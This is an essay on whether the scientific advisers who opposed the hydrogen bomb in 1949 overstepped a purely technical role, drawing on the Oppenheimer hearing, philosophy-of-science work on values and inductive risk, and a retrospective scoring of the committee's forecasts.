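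Gray and Morgan's position falls somewhere between the middle and strong versions of the rule. They let the adviser hold a moral opinion, and perhaps voice it, but objected when it had an effect. It is hard to see how an adviser could obey such a rule. The AEC consulted its committee in order to be influenced by it, and how persuasive the advice was depended partly on its readers. A moral argument that is proper to voice doesn't become improper because somebody finds it convincing. The worry would make more sense if Oppenheimer had presented a moral objection as a technical one, so that laymen deferred to it for the wrong reason. Gray and Morgan did not say that he had. They also wrote that they had not tried to appraise anybody's technical judgments about the programme, and they could not have shown it without doing so.

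In the second half of the sentence, Gray and Morgan wrote that the same convictions were "not necessarily related to the protection of the strongest offensive military interests" of the country. Time's *A Matter of Character* called the statement cryptic and took it to refer to Oppenheimer's efforts to shift American air power from offence towards defence. It may, but the sentence directly follows a passage about his opinions on the hydrogen bomb and reads as a qualification of that passage. On either reading, Gray and Morgan were taking a side on a strategic question, whether a country is safer with a stronger offence or a better defence. An adviser who pressed for a stronger offence on non-technical grounds would have departed just as far from technical judgment, but the second half of their complaint would not have applied to him.

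Gray and Morgan also faulted Oppenheimer for what he failed to do after Truman's order. He had not shown the "enthusiastic support" they expected of the government's chief atomic adviser, and he had not let other scientists know that he had given up his earlier position. Elsewhere they wanted a scientist's advice to be "uncolored and uninfluenced by considerations of an emotional character", a phrase that Time reported. The two demands are compatible if an adviser, like a civil servant, might be expected to stay dispassionate before a decision and loyal after it. But Gray and Morgan had objected to Oppenheimer's influence against the hydrogen bomb, and by complaining about his lack of enthusiasm they were asking him to use his standing among physicists to win support for it, which isn't a technical task.

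### What his lawyers and colleagues answered

Oppenheimer's lawyers, led by Lloyd Garrison, replied within days with an argument about the position of scientists in general. According to Polenberg, their letter of 1 June asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a security board might later weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program". Time quoted the lawyers asking whether a loyal scientist gave advice at his peril unless he could guarantee that his views were "unaffected by his heart and his spirit", which they said was contrary to all experience. Another question it quoted was whether he was at risk if he believed in a proper balance between offensive and defensive weapons.

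The lawyers' questions show the standard the majority had used, but they do not quite answer the charge. A critic could accept that an adviser has moral feelings and ask only that he leave them out of his report, as Bethe had done when he spoke to the committee in 1949. Time complained that the two sides were talking past each other, because the board had found fault with one man's character and his lawyers had answered on behalf of all scientists. Time thought the board was wrong if it wanted advisers to live in a political and moral vacuum, but right if it meant that no scientist should be able to veto a vital project because of political misgivings. The second point is again the weak version of the charge, because the committee had no veto in 1949.

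The lawyers had a stronger case about consequences. Gray and Morgan believed that a concerted effort would have begun earlier if Oppenheimer had supported it. In their brief of 7 June, which the Federation of American Scientists outlined, the lawyers replied that the only delay that could be connected with the advice was the time between the committee's report and Truman's decision. They thought this was short enough for such a momentous question, and that the discussion would have taken as long without Oppenheimer because the other members also had strong views. Teller estimated a much longer delay, about four years, but he based this on the moral support he thought Oppenheimer and others should have given the work from 1945, and he conceded that it was very much a matter of opinion. His estimate is therefore not evidence about the effect of the advice of October 1949.

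Ward Evans, the third member of the Gray Board, wanted to restore the clearance and wrote that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb". His dissent was the board's only official opinion in Oppenheimer's favour, but it barely discusses the proper role of an adviser. Polenberg offers a possible explanation. Gray thought Evans's first draft was so badly written that it would embarrass the board, and he had Robb, who had cross-examined Oppenheimer for the other side, help rewrite it.

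The council of the American Physical Society made a different argument in a statement of 12 June. Its members said that they could not judge whether Oppenheimer met the requirements for clearance. But he had been asked for his advice on a difficult technical and policy matter, and they worried that a man who feared punishment for unpopular advice might offer advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". The society's president that year was Bethe, who had said less in 1949 than the colleagues he was now defending. According to Physics Today, the council had drafted one statement in case the charges failed and another in case Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and the published text used much of the second.

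This is a good argument because even a critic who wants only physics from advisers can accept it. An estimate of the odds that a weapon will work has political consequences too, and advisers who have seen a colleague punished over policy may shade their own estimates. The council gave no evidence that this had happened. The argument also concerns only punishment, and an adviser can overstep without deserving to be punished. I. I. Rabi, who had co-written the minority annex, gave the Gray Board a simpler remedy: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". On that view, the government can drop an adviser whose opinions it finds useless or presumptuous without any finding about his character.

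Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, told the three board members that they had made a mistake. He thought they should have refused to hear the case until the AEC rewrote its charges, because the charges could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions. In his words, Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions, and had the temerity to express them". In their report, Gray and Morgan denied that anyone should be tried for expressing opinions, and blamed part of the misunderstanding on newspapers that had split one paragraph of the charges into four. But they also listed Oppenheimer's conduct on the hydrogen bomb among the considerations that controlled their recommendation, which makes their denial less convincing.

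Two members of the three-man board complained that Oppenheimer had left his role as a scientific adviser, but Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, chose not to use that complaint when he took over the case. On 12 June he sent the commissioners his own recommendation against Oppenheimer. Polenberg notes that Nichols left out all the allegations about the hydrogen bomb and instead questioned Oppenheimer's truthfulness.

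### Murray's distinction

Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners who made the final decision, voted to deny Oppenheimer clearance. He was harsher than the Gray Board, calling Oppenheimer disloyal because of his associations and his lack of cooperation with security officers. But in his *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Thomas E. Murray* (1954), he dismissed the hydrogen bomb charge, even though he thought Oppenheimer's advice was wrong on its technical and political points.

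Murray first conceded that Oppenheimer's errors of judgment might have harmed the country's security, but thought it "unwise, unjust, and dangerous" to use such errors later to indict a man's loyalty or character. Americans in responsible positions had made damaging errors before, he wrote, without losing their country's trust. That is a reply to Teller. It is also a reason to keep complaints about bad advice separate from complaints about improper advice, because if officials can punish an adviser for being wrong, few people will care whether he also exceeded his role.

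Murray argued that Oppenheimer's moral opinions "possess no special authority", because Oppenheimer was not an expert in morality. But he thought Oppenheimer was "quite right in advancing moral reasons" for his attitude to the bomb. Murray explained that "the scientist is a man before he is a technician" and, like anyone else, should be alert to the moral issues in his work and has a right to voice his doubts.

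The slogan about experts on tap gets much of its appeal from treating physicists' lack of special authority on ethics as a reason for them to keep quiet about it. Knowing how deuterium burns gives nobody an insight into the ethics of killing civilians, so Truman had no reason to give the moral sentences in the report extra weight because Fermi had signed them. He still had reason to consider whether they were true. If lack of special authority were a reason for silence, nearly everyone involved would have had to keep silent, including Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs.

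Murray also distinguished what he called the external forum of action from the internal forum of thought and belief. A government could demand reasonable service from a citizen and judge how well he gave it, but it "cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm". But he held that intellectual freedom did not permit a man to block established government policies against the considered judgment of those responsible for them. This is roughly the weak version of the rule. When the committee wrote its report, the government had no established policy on the Super to block, because Truman did not decide until three months later. According to the lawyers' summary of the board's own findings, Oppenheimer did not openly oppose the project or decline to cooperate after Truman's decision.

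Murray's defence has a gap. He grounds the right to voice moral doubts in a scientist's responsibilities as a man and a citizen, but in October 1949 the eight members were writing an official document as a committee that Congress had set up to advise on technical matters. Someone could agree with Murray's whole opinion and still think that the members should have sent the AEC a technical report and expressed their moral views as other citizens do, in a newspaper or a letter to a senator. But what the members knew about the Super was secret, so they could not freely do this.

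### Elected officials and a secret question

Most versions of the rule rest on an argument about democracy. Building a weapon that can destroy a city and everything around it is a choice about what a country is prepared to do and what risks its people will run. Those people can vote out a president who chooses badly, but not an adviser like Fermi. If the advisers' prestige gives their moral and strategic opinions more weight than they deserve, a small unelected group gains an advantage over everyone else in a matter that belongs to everyone. Harold Laski, a British political theorist, had made a related case before the war in his essay "The Limitations of the Expert". He argued that specialists tend to lose in breadth and common sense what they gain in depth, so the statesman should use their knowledge but judge for himself how it fits with everything else.

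One reply is that scientists often have more political influence than authority, but so do ministers, doctors, educators and business people. *Room for Argument*, published in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, made this point in 1955. It was responding to a complaint about the chemist Harold Urey, who had questioned the fairness of the Rosenberg trial. The complaint was that he knew no more about justice than people who could not make heavy water. The defence works for Urey, who was speaking in public where anyone could answer him, but it works less well for a committee that advises the government in private.

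On its own, the argument from democracy supports only the weak version, that Truman should decide. The middle and strong versions also require that he decides less freely when his advisers tell him what they think. That could happen if, for instance, a president came to believe that only the scientists understood the question, or feared the political consequences of overruling them. There is little sign of it here. By January Truman had a case for building the Super and a case against. The advice gave him one more option, and he refused it without difficulty.

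Secrecy provides a further defence of the advisers. In an open debate, a technical adviser can reasonably leave morality alone, because churches, newspapers, opposition politicians and philosophers will bring it up. The strong version of the criticism assumes that somebody else is free to speak. In the autumn of 1949, some of the people who could have raised the moral question were not free to do so, and many did not know there was anything to discuss. The government classified the facts that made the Super different from an atomic bomb, including its likely size. The members of the committee had to keep quiet in public even after Truman's decision, and their report stayed secret until 1974. If everyone with a clearance had kept strictly to his own speciality, the moral question might have reached the President only by accident.

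This reply is easy to overstate. Some elected officials did know about the Super, and McMahon argued for it as hard as anyone. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth opposed it from inside the AEC, though they had read the advisers' report first. The secret was also partly out. Truman complained of public excitement, which shows that people outside the government were arguing about the bomb, though they had no official account of how large it might be or what it would do.

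Secrecy also supports the critics' case, because outsiders cannot correct the mistakes of advisers who work in secret. A specialist on Soviet policy who thought the majority was naive about setting an example could not write an article saying so, because he could not read the annex. The committee never got to answer even the Joint Chiefs' critique. So secrecy makes it important for advisers to raise a moral or strategic question, but it also makes it riskier to rely on their answer. It justifies telling the President that the question exists and what depends on it, and it gives him a reason to seek other opinions before accepting the advisers' view. Carroll Wilson had suggested a separate panel for this purpose. The majority went beyond raising the question when they wrote that the Super "should never be produced". They were entitled to say this because the AEC had asked them what it should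 do, not because the work was secret.

The advisers had proposed a way to return the question to the public by asking for declassification and a public statement about the weapon. Critics who feared that a small circle of experts would settle the matter among themselves had reason to support this recommendation. No such statement appeared before Truman decided. A much fuller account of the advisers' reasons came out in June 1954, more than four years after his decision, when the AEC published the 992-page transcript of the Gray Board hearing. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that this apparently contradicted the AEC's assurance to each witness that it would not initiate any releases about the proceedings. The transcript included this explanation from Hartley Rowe, the engineer on the committee: "I don't like to see women and children killed wholesale."

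## Can technical advice about a weapon be free of value judgments?

Anyone who thinks the advisers of 1949 should have kept to physics assumes that they could have. Gray and Morgan wanted a scientist's advice to be free of emotional colouring. Oppenheimer's defenders at the American Physical Society also assumed that technically valid advice was distinct from politically safe advice. If nobody can write a purely technical report on a weapon, advisers cannot follow the strong version of the rule, and its supporters have to say which values they would allow.

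Philosophers of science discuss this problem in terms of the value-free ideal. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) defines it as the view that the justification of scientific findings should not rest on moral, political or other "non-epistemic" values. Epistemic values, such as accuracy and consistency, are those by which scientists judge how good a theory is. Betz defends the ideal partly with the same argument about democracy that supports the slogan, since experts could also set a country's goals by building their own values into their findings.

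Douglas, in *Values in Science*, explains that defenders of the value-free ideal let social and ethical values influence which projects scientists take up and which methods they consider acceptable. They exclude those values only from how scientists draw conclusions from evidence. So Bethe could stay out of the Super project for moral reasons without violating the ideal, but he would have violated it if those reasons had affected his estimate of whether the weapon would work.

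### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter at this last step. ("Qua" means "in the capacity of".) He published the paper fifteen months before the Gray Board began its hearings. He was working on a Navy project at the time and added a note that the opinions were his own, not the Navy's.

Rudner looked for value judgments inside the scientific method itself. He did not rely on the familiar points that scientists have feelings, or that somebody has to choose which problems to study, because he saw some force in his opponents' replies. They could say that good scientists try to keep their feelings out of their results, and that choosing a problem comes before the science starts.

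Rudner argues that scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is an ethical question. A drug company should want very good evidence that a toxic ingredient is below the lethal dose, while a factory can accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and later versions of Rudner's argument are called the argument from inductive risk.

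Suppose an adviser must tell the government either "feasible" or "not feasible" about a weapon, and he puts the probability that it is feasible at p. Wrongly reporting "feasible" does an amount of harm A, perhaps through wasted reactors and neglected fission bombs. Wrongly reporting "not feasible" does an amount of harm B, perhaps because an enemy gets the weapon first. Correct reports do no harm.

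- If he reports "feasible", he is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A.
- If he reports "not feasible", he is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is pB.

"Feasible" is the better report when (1 − p)A is less than pB, or equivalently when p > A/(A + B). This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, A and B. Two advisers might both put the probability at 0.55, but the first thinks that missing a workable weapon would be four times as bad as pursuing an unworkable one, and the second thinks the reverse.

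| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly reporting "feasible" (A) | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of wrongly reporting "not feasible" (B) | 4 | 1 |
| Threshold, A/(A + B) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of "feasible" at p = 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Expected cost of "not feasible" at p = 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Report | Feasible | Not feasible |

The two advisers agree on all the physics and give the government opposite reports.

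Rudner's example from weapons work was the first atomic explosion. He wanted to know how sure the wartime scientists had required themselves to be that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they chose that level of certainty, and whether they had consciously considered the question at all. If such a disaster is a million times worse than cancelling a safe test, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.999999 for the probability that the test is safe. Choosing that ratio requires comparing the value of the bomb with the value of everything the explosion might destroy.

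In a milder case in 1949, Strauss and the committee's six-member majority started from much the same odds, but Strauss told Truman that the Super appeared feasible, while the majority wrote that it was by no means certain that anyone could develop it. Strauss was more afraid of being without the weapon, and the majority was more afraid of a headlong effort to build it. This is what we would expect from Rudner's argument, though it doesn't prove that their fears influenced their wording.

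### Giving the odds and stopping there

A natural reply is that the two advisers could have reported a probability of 0.55 instead of saying "feasible" or "not feasible", and let the government apply its own threshold. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that this is the scientist's proper role. He considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, and the same evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis outright must therefore fail either the doctor or the vet. If he gives them both the probability, each can make the right decision.

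Advice about the Super also had several kinds of user. An AEC official deciding whether to divert neutrons from fission bombs might have wanted odds well above even. Someone planning civil defence might have prepared for a Soviet Super even if its chance was only one in ten. An answer of "feasible" or "not feasible" would have served one of them badly. The committee gave a probability, "better than even chance", which is roughly what Jeffrey would recommend seven years later.

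Rudner had already answered this reply. A scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and must have decided that the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these might be fatal to it, insisting only that they could not save the idea that scientists accept hypotheses. He also pointed out that his account does not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

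Rudner's answer matters more in some cases than in others. If the true figure were 0.45 or 0.65, the first adviser in the table would still report "feasible" and the second would still report "not feasible". An error in a probability does harm only if it moves the figure across someone's threshold, and a modest error often won't.

The committee's estimate was harder to use, because "better than even" covers everything from 51 per cent to near certainty. A government that required a probability of 0.8 could not have told from it whether to proceed. The committee said it could not give a specific probability for any particular design, and it did not explain how it had arrived at the overall estimate. A member whose own estimate was close to a half also had to decide whether to sign the phrase, which depended on whether he thought it worse to overstate the chance or to understate it. Steele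 argues more generally, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that science advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, including the form in which they must communicate their results.

### Hedging

Betz agrees with Jeffrey that scientists should not make flat assertions, but disagrees that they must always give probabilities instead. Advisers who cannot justify a probability can give a range, say that an outcome is possible, or make the claim conditional on an assumption. They can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as the facts governments already take for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic and that coal burns. Advisers who don't know the answer can say so, and that statement is also well supported.

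He imagines a frank scientist who tells policymakers which consequences of each option she can and cannot rule out, then lets them decide how much risk to run. His real-world example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a process that scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each.

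The debate over the Super partly supports him. The Joint Chiefs argued that a Soviet monopoly of the weapon would be intolerable. This argument requires only that the Soviets might succeed in building it, which nobody on either side denied. An adviser can say that something is possible without deciding how much evidence is enough, and that statement alone can influence policy.

Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus against the value-free ideal and describes two problems with hedging. The first is that hedging makes a claim more certain by making it less informative. An adviser who told Truman only that the Super might or might not work could not have been wrong, but would have been almost useless. To decide how far to hedge, an adviser must weigh the harm a mistake would do against the harm of leaving the President uninformed, which is a value judgment. The second problem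 is that scientists make many uncertain choices about methods, data and models long before they reach a conclusion. They cannot pass all of these on to an official, and the consequences of getting one wrong may have little to do with the final question.

*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, adds that even the climate panel still has to "translate" its claims. Betz had conceded that scientists may lack the resources to find and state every uncertainty, but he replied that an ideal is something to come close to. A committee that wrote its report on a Sunday is a fair example of scientists with limited resources.

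*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends hedging more narrowly, and its position seems the better guide for a committee like this one. It argues that scientists should hedge when the unhedged claim depends on standards that are not widely shared. The 1949 advisers' report was secret, so nobody outside the government could know how they weighed one kind of error against another. They therefore had more reason than most scientists to state probabilities instead of a flat conclusion.

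### Fear of being wrong and fear of being right

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) distinguishes a direct role for values from an indirect one. A value plays a direct role when it is a reason for the choice itself, as when a researcher refuses to experiment on people without their consent. It plays an indirect role when it only helps decide how much uncertainty to accept, based on how bad a mistake would be. Douglas accepts direct roles in choosing problems, ruling out unethical methods and deciding how to use the results. When scientists judge what is true, she allows only the indirect role. She gives the example of a scientist who sees something in the data because they want to see it, which she considers unacceptable.

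Douglas's main case is research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats given different doses over two years. Pathologists later re-examined the rats' liver slides twice, and the three evaluations produced different tumour counts. In the last, in 1990, seven pathologists disagreed so much that they classified slides by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as cancer will probably overstate the danger and burden industry with needless regulation, while counting none will understate it and expose the public. Douglas argues that the pathologists had to consider these consequences because the evidence did not settle the borderline cases. Hiding the doses from them would not have removed the problem, since they could recognise the damage in livers from the two higher doses.

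The formula includes only the costs of mistakes. Suppose an adviser also puts a cost C on correctly reporting that a weapon is feasible, because he dreads what the government will do with the news. The expected cost of reporting "feasible" becomes (1 − p)A + pC, while the cost of "not feasible" is still pB. If C is larger than B, "not feasible" always has the lower expected cost, even when he is certain that the weapon will work, so the evidence no longer affects what he reports. Carl Hempel, the philosopher from whom Douglas took the term "inductive risk", wanted scientists to assign values to correct outcomes as well as to errors. The arithmetic therefore allows C, and the adviser himself has to leave it out.

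The distinction between direct and indirect roles for values clarifies the suspicion that Oppenheimer had understated the prospects of the Super to support a moral objection. His values would have played an indirect role if he had demanded strong evidence because he feared an expensive failure, but a direct role if he had lowered his estimate because he feared success. In the second case he would have misled the government. The committee put the odds of success at better than even, which gives little support to the charge that he did so.

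But both motives could produce the same cautious sentence, and an outsider would find it hard to tell them apart. Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, notes that philosophers have drawn the distinction in several ways, and that it could serve either as part of an ideal or as a tool for policing how values affect science. In *Douglas on Values* (2013), Elliott accepts that Douglas's critique significantly challenges the value-free ideal, but finds that her own proposal can be read in two ways. For weapons advice, the distinction probably works better as a rule for advisers to apply to themselves than as one for a security board to enforce.

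Other philosophers think Douglas has conceded too much. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that anyone who lets non-epistemic values into the justification of hypotheses must also accept some of the questionable practices that have left many published results impossible to reproduce. That is a serious worry where the scientist has a stake in the answer, as nearly everyone who worked on the Super did. Douglas can reply that a researcher who bends results to fit a wish has given values a direct role, but this reply depends on her distinction between direct and indirect roles. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, holds that the argument from such risks is a powerful criticism of value-free science but doesn't completely refute it. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply.

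### What to measure and what to mention

An adviser who hedges perfectly and never lets a wish affect an estimate still has to decide what to estimate. Pike's letter had asked about far more than the Super, and Oppenheimer told Lilienthal that many questions would have to wait for the committee's next meeting, in December. Giving the Super priority was a judgment about what mattered most that weekend. Betz would not object, because he thinks the choice of question does not affect whether the answer is justified. So every sentence in a report can meet his ideal even though the choice of what to include depends on somebody's values.

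For example, the committee introduced its verdict on cost with the words "if one uses the strict criteria of damage area per dollar". This is the kind of conditional statement Betz recommends, because the committee doesn't have to endorse the measure. But the committee still had to choose the measure, and others would have given different answers.

Senator McMahon's comparison of one Super with 143 fission bombs illustrates this. He compared only the area damaged, 1,000 square miles in both cases, or about seven for each fission bomb. But about 15 fission bombs would cover a city of 100 square miles, so against that target the Super is worth about 15, and the other 900 square miles of damage have no military use. Pike's question whether a Super was worth two, five or fifty existing weapons cannot be answered until somebody decides what counts. In 1954 Oppenheimer summarised the report for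 the Gray Board by saying that the weapon was not economical in damage per dollar except against very large targets, and that even for those it was uncertain.

Damage area per dollar also treats every additional square mile of destruction as a gain, whereas in the annexes that added destruction is a reason against building the weapon. An adviser who reported only the cost comparison might have looked more neutral than Fermi and Rabi, but his measure would have given no weight to the deaths of the people living in the area destroyed.

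The committee also had to choose which effects to describe. Part II covers blast, heat over a comparable area, and "very grave contamination problems", which designers could easily make worse, or might perhaps reduce, by surrounding the deuterium with uranium or another material. It also mentions the destruction of "innumerable human lives". The members could have left out the deaths without making the rest of the description false, but readers would have learned less about what the weapon does. It would be strange for a rule meant to keep advisers to the facts to have that result.

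Sometimes a single question involves both the choice of which effects to report and the choice of how much evidence to require. Physics and biology determine whether it would take ten Supers or many hundreds to pollute the atmosphere dangerously, the point on which Strauss had disputed earlier fears. But an adviser who wrongly reports the high number might help to poison a large part of the world, while wrongly reporting the low number might deprive the country of a weapon. If the evidence did not settle the question, the responsible course was to give both figures and the reasons for each.

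### From weighing errors to giving moral advice

Even if advisers cannot avoid value judgments, the argument from inductive risk does not show that Fermi and Rabi were right to state theirs openly and recommend accordingly. The argument concerns how much evidence is enough to accept a factual claim. Fermi and Rabi's statement that it was wrong to begin the programme was a moral judgment, and they would have had the same objection whether the probability of success was 0.2 or 0.9.

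The values can also come from someone other than the adviser. An official could tell the committee how bad he thought each kind of error would be, and the members could apply his weights even if they disagreed with them. They could also use a measure of damage that the Pentagon had chosen. The advice would still depend on values, but they would come from people whom voters could remove, at least indirectly. In practice, advisers make too many small choices for officials to supply all the weights, so some of the advisers' own judgments will remain. That is a reason to tell the reader about the important ones, but it does not entitle anyone to add a judgment about whether the country should have the weapon.

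In Douglas's terms, a moral recommendation gives values a direct role in deciding what to do with knowledge. She thinks values belong in that decision, but it doesn't follow that a technical committee should apply them. The advisers need another justification for doing so, such as Pike's broad questions or Murray's point that a scientist is a man before he is a technician.

Critics can still argue that the committee should have left out its moral recommendations, but not that the remaining report would have been neutral. A report that gave only the odds of success, the yield and the damage per dollar would also have rested on a view about what the President needed to know.

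## Were the advisers' judgments outside physics any good?

People who want advisers to keep to their own subject usually believe that advisers are unreliable outside it. We can test that belief on the General Advisory Committee, whose report of 30 October 1949 made claims about both physics and strategy. By the end of 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs, and many of those claims had turned out right or wrong. We can therefore judge the members' record on strategy by comparing it with their record in their own field.

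### Scoring the forecasts

The United States exploded its first true Super, a device called Mike, at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, three years and two days after the report. Mike released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, or 10 megatons. It weighed more than 50 tons and burned liquid deuterium, so it was hardly a practical weapon. Bravo, exploded on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons, about 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Its solid fuel made it suitable for delivery by aircraft.

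On 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested the Layer Cake, a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. *The Race Accelerates* (Goncharov, 1996), a history by a physicist from the Soviet weapons programme, puts its yield at about 0.4 megatons. The design could not be scaled up to multi-megaton yields. The Soviet Union first tested a true Super on 22 November 1955, dropping it from a bomber (*Sakharov's turning point*, 2014). Its yield is usually estimated at 1.6 megatons, which the designers had cut by about half to protect people living near the test site.

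| Claim in the 1949 report | Kind | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than even chance of a weapon within five years | Technical | Mike in 1952, Bravo in 1954 | Right, by an unforeseen design |
| No limit to the power except delivery | Technical | Bravo yielded about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs | Right |
| Smaller Supers had no chance of being economical | Technical | Both countries came to rely on them | Wrong |
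| Other countries could probably detect a test | Technical | The Americans detected the 1953 test and saw that it was partly thermonuclear | Right |
| "By no means certain" that the Soviets would succeed within a decade | Strategic | They succeeded in six years | Misleading |
| An American programme would not deter the Soviets | Strategic | They went ahead, and American tests spurred them on | Right |
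| Atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation | Strategic | No war tested it | Plausible |
| American restraint could set an example | Strategic | Nobody tried it | Doubtful |

The committee's estimate for the five-year period was right, but its members had in mind a different bomb, in which burning tritium would ignite the deuterium. Edward Teller had already found a major difficulty with this scheme during the war, according to *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1982), which Bethe wrote in 1954 but could not publish until the government declassified it. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found another way, in which radiation from a fission bomb first compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. Nobody made the earlier scheme work. The committee had thought that theory alone could not be decisive, but the Soviets abandoned their own version, called the Tube,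 early in 1954 after two groups of theorists showed that it could not produce a nuclear detonation.

One correct forecast is also weak evidence that the forecaster's probability was accurate, because someone who put the odds at 51 per cent and someone who put them at 95 would both have been counted right.

The committee's clearest mistake was in its own field. It saw "no chance" that smaller Supers could compete with fission bombs, partly because it thought the weapon needed tritium, a costly material, "in overwhelming probability". But the Bravo test burned lithium deuteride, a solid in which the explosion's own neutrons turn lithium into tritium. The Soviet bomb of 1955 used the same material, with no tritium added beforehand. Designers had known about the lithium method for years, but in 1949 they lacked a good way to ignite the fuel. Once they had one, they could build small hydrogen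 bombs as well as enormous ones. The W76 warhead, which American submarines have carried since the late 1970s, yields about 100 kilotons. By the cube-root rule for blast, it devastates about three and a half times as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb.

This matters to the moral argument because the advisers had inferred the weapon's immorality partly from its size. Fermi and Rabi wrote that such a weapon "cannot be confined to a military objective" by its very nature. That is true of Bravo but not of every hydrogen bomb. The W76 could destroy a naval base without destroying a region, though many people would still die if the base were near a city. So part of the report's moral case failed because weapon design changed, not because physicists reason badly about morality. The advisers could not reasonably have anticipated an invention that Teller had not yet made. But they were more confident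 about the smallest useful size than the evidence allowed, and they could have written that it was uncertain.

The majority's statement about the Soviet timetable was weaker than it looks. They wrote only that Soviet success within a decade was "by no means certain", which would have been true even if the chance had been 90 per cent. But it would have given a reader misplaced reassurance. Lilienthal and the other four AEC commissioners did better in their memorandum to Truman, where they wrote that the Soviets could probably develop a bomb in about the time the Americans would need. This was too pessimistic by a factor of two, because the Americans tested Mike two years and nine months after Truman's order, while the Soviets needed five years and nine months from their own government's order of February 1950.

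The committee did about as well on strategy as on physics. One of its strategic claims was right, one was misleading, and two remain untested. That is a small sample. The untested claims matter most because the case for refusing the Super depended on what would have happened if the United States had followed the advice.

### What would a delay have cost?

The physicist Herbert York tried to answer that question in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* in 1975. He was not an obvious ally of the committee, because he had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up in 1952 partly to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine that published the article called the advice "basically correct" in its summary.

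York assumed the worst about Soviet intentions. In his alternative histories the United States renounces the Super in January 1950 and the Soviet Union goes ahead anyway. The Americans still follow the rest of the committee's advice, so they improve their fission bombs and test boosters. By November 1952 they have also tested King, an all-fission bomb that in reality yielded 500 kilotons that month. When the Soviets test the Layer Cake in August 1953, Washington learns from debris collected by American aircraft that the bomb was partly thermonuclear, and begins a crash programme with far more support than the 1950 programme had.

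York then estimated that if the Americans repeated the pace of the real programme, they would test something like Mike in April 1956. He thought they would probably be a little quicker, because by 1953 they would have had faster computers and data from the booster tests.

| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American Super | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
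| First Soviet Super | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the two countries get the bomb within a few months of each other. York thought such a gap would not matter, because building a large stock of weapons takes several years after a successful test, and the United States had the greater capacity to produce them. In the more probable case, the Americans are still ahead. York also allowed for a better outcome, in which the delay lasts until Eisenhower and Khrushchev are in power and agree to limit the weapon. He put the chance of that at much less than even, but thought it worth a small risk.

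His most probable case assumes that the Soviets would have been slower without an American bomb to follow. York had little access to Soviet evidence, but the history that Goncharov published 21 years later mostly supports him. A month after Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet programme, told its scientists to "marshal every effort" on their own bomb. In November 1953 the Soviet government ordered a more powerful version of the Layer Cake, which turned out to hold little promise and used up the theorists' time. When accounts of Bravo reached them, they concluded that an effective method must exist and that it could be neither the Tube nor the Layer Cake. They found it in March and April 1954. Without Mike and Bravo they might have gone on improving the Layer Cake for years, although some of them had begun looking for a two-stage design before Mike.

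Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes the speed of the Soviet discovery as an unsolved puzzle, and some people suspect espionage. York's argument holds whether or not the Soviets stole the method, because they could not have stolen it from the Americans if the Americans had not invented it.

York's assumption about American progress is less secure. Teller and Ulam found their design during the final calculations for George, a 1951 thermonuclear experiment that York described as a response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. A country that had renounced the Super might not have run George. York had to assume that the same idea, or one as good, would still have come a few years later, but the timing of inventions is hard to predict. If the idea had taken two years longer than he assumed, the first American Super would have come in 1957 or 1958, and in York's worst case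 only the Soviets would have had the weapon for about two years.

York thought that even if the Soviet Union had had a few larger bombs, the large American stock of fission bombs, with the 500-kiloton King for the biggest targets, would have been enough. By the same cube-root rule, a 1.6-megaton bomb devastates only about twice the area that King does. By 1955 the United States had roughly 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200. It is hard to see how a Soviet leader could have thought that a few larger bombs made him safe from thousands of smaller ones, though nobody can show that he would not have been tempted.

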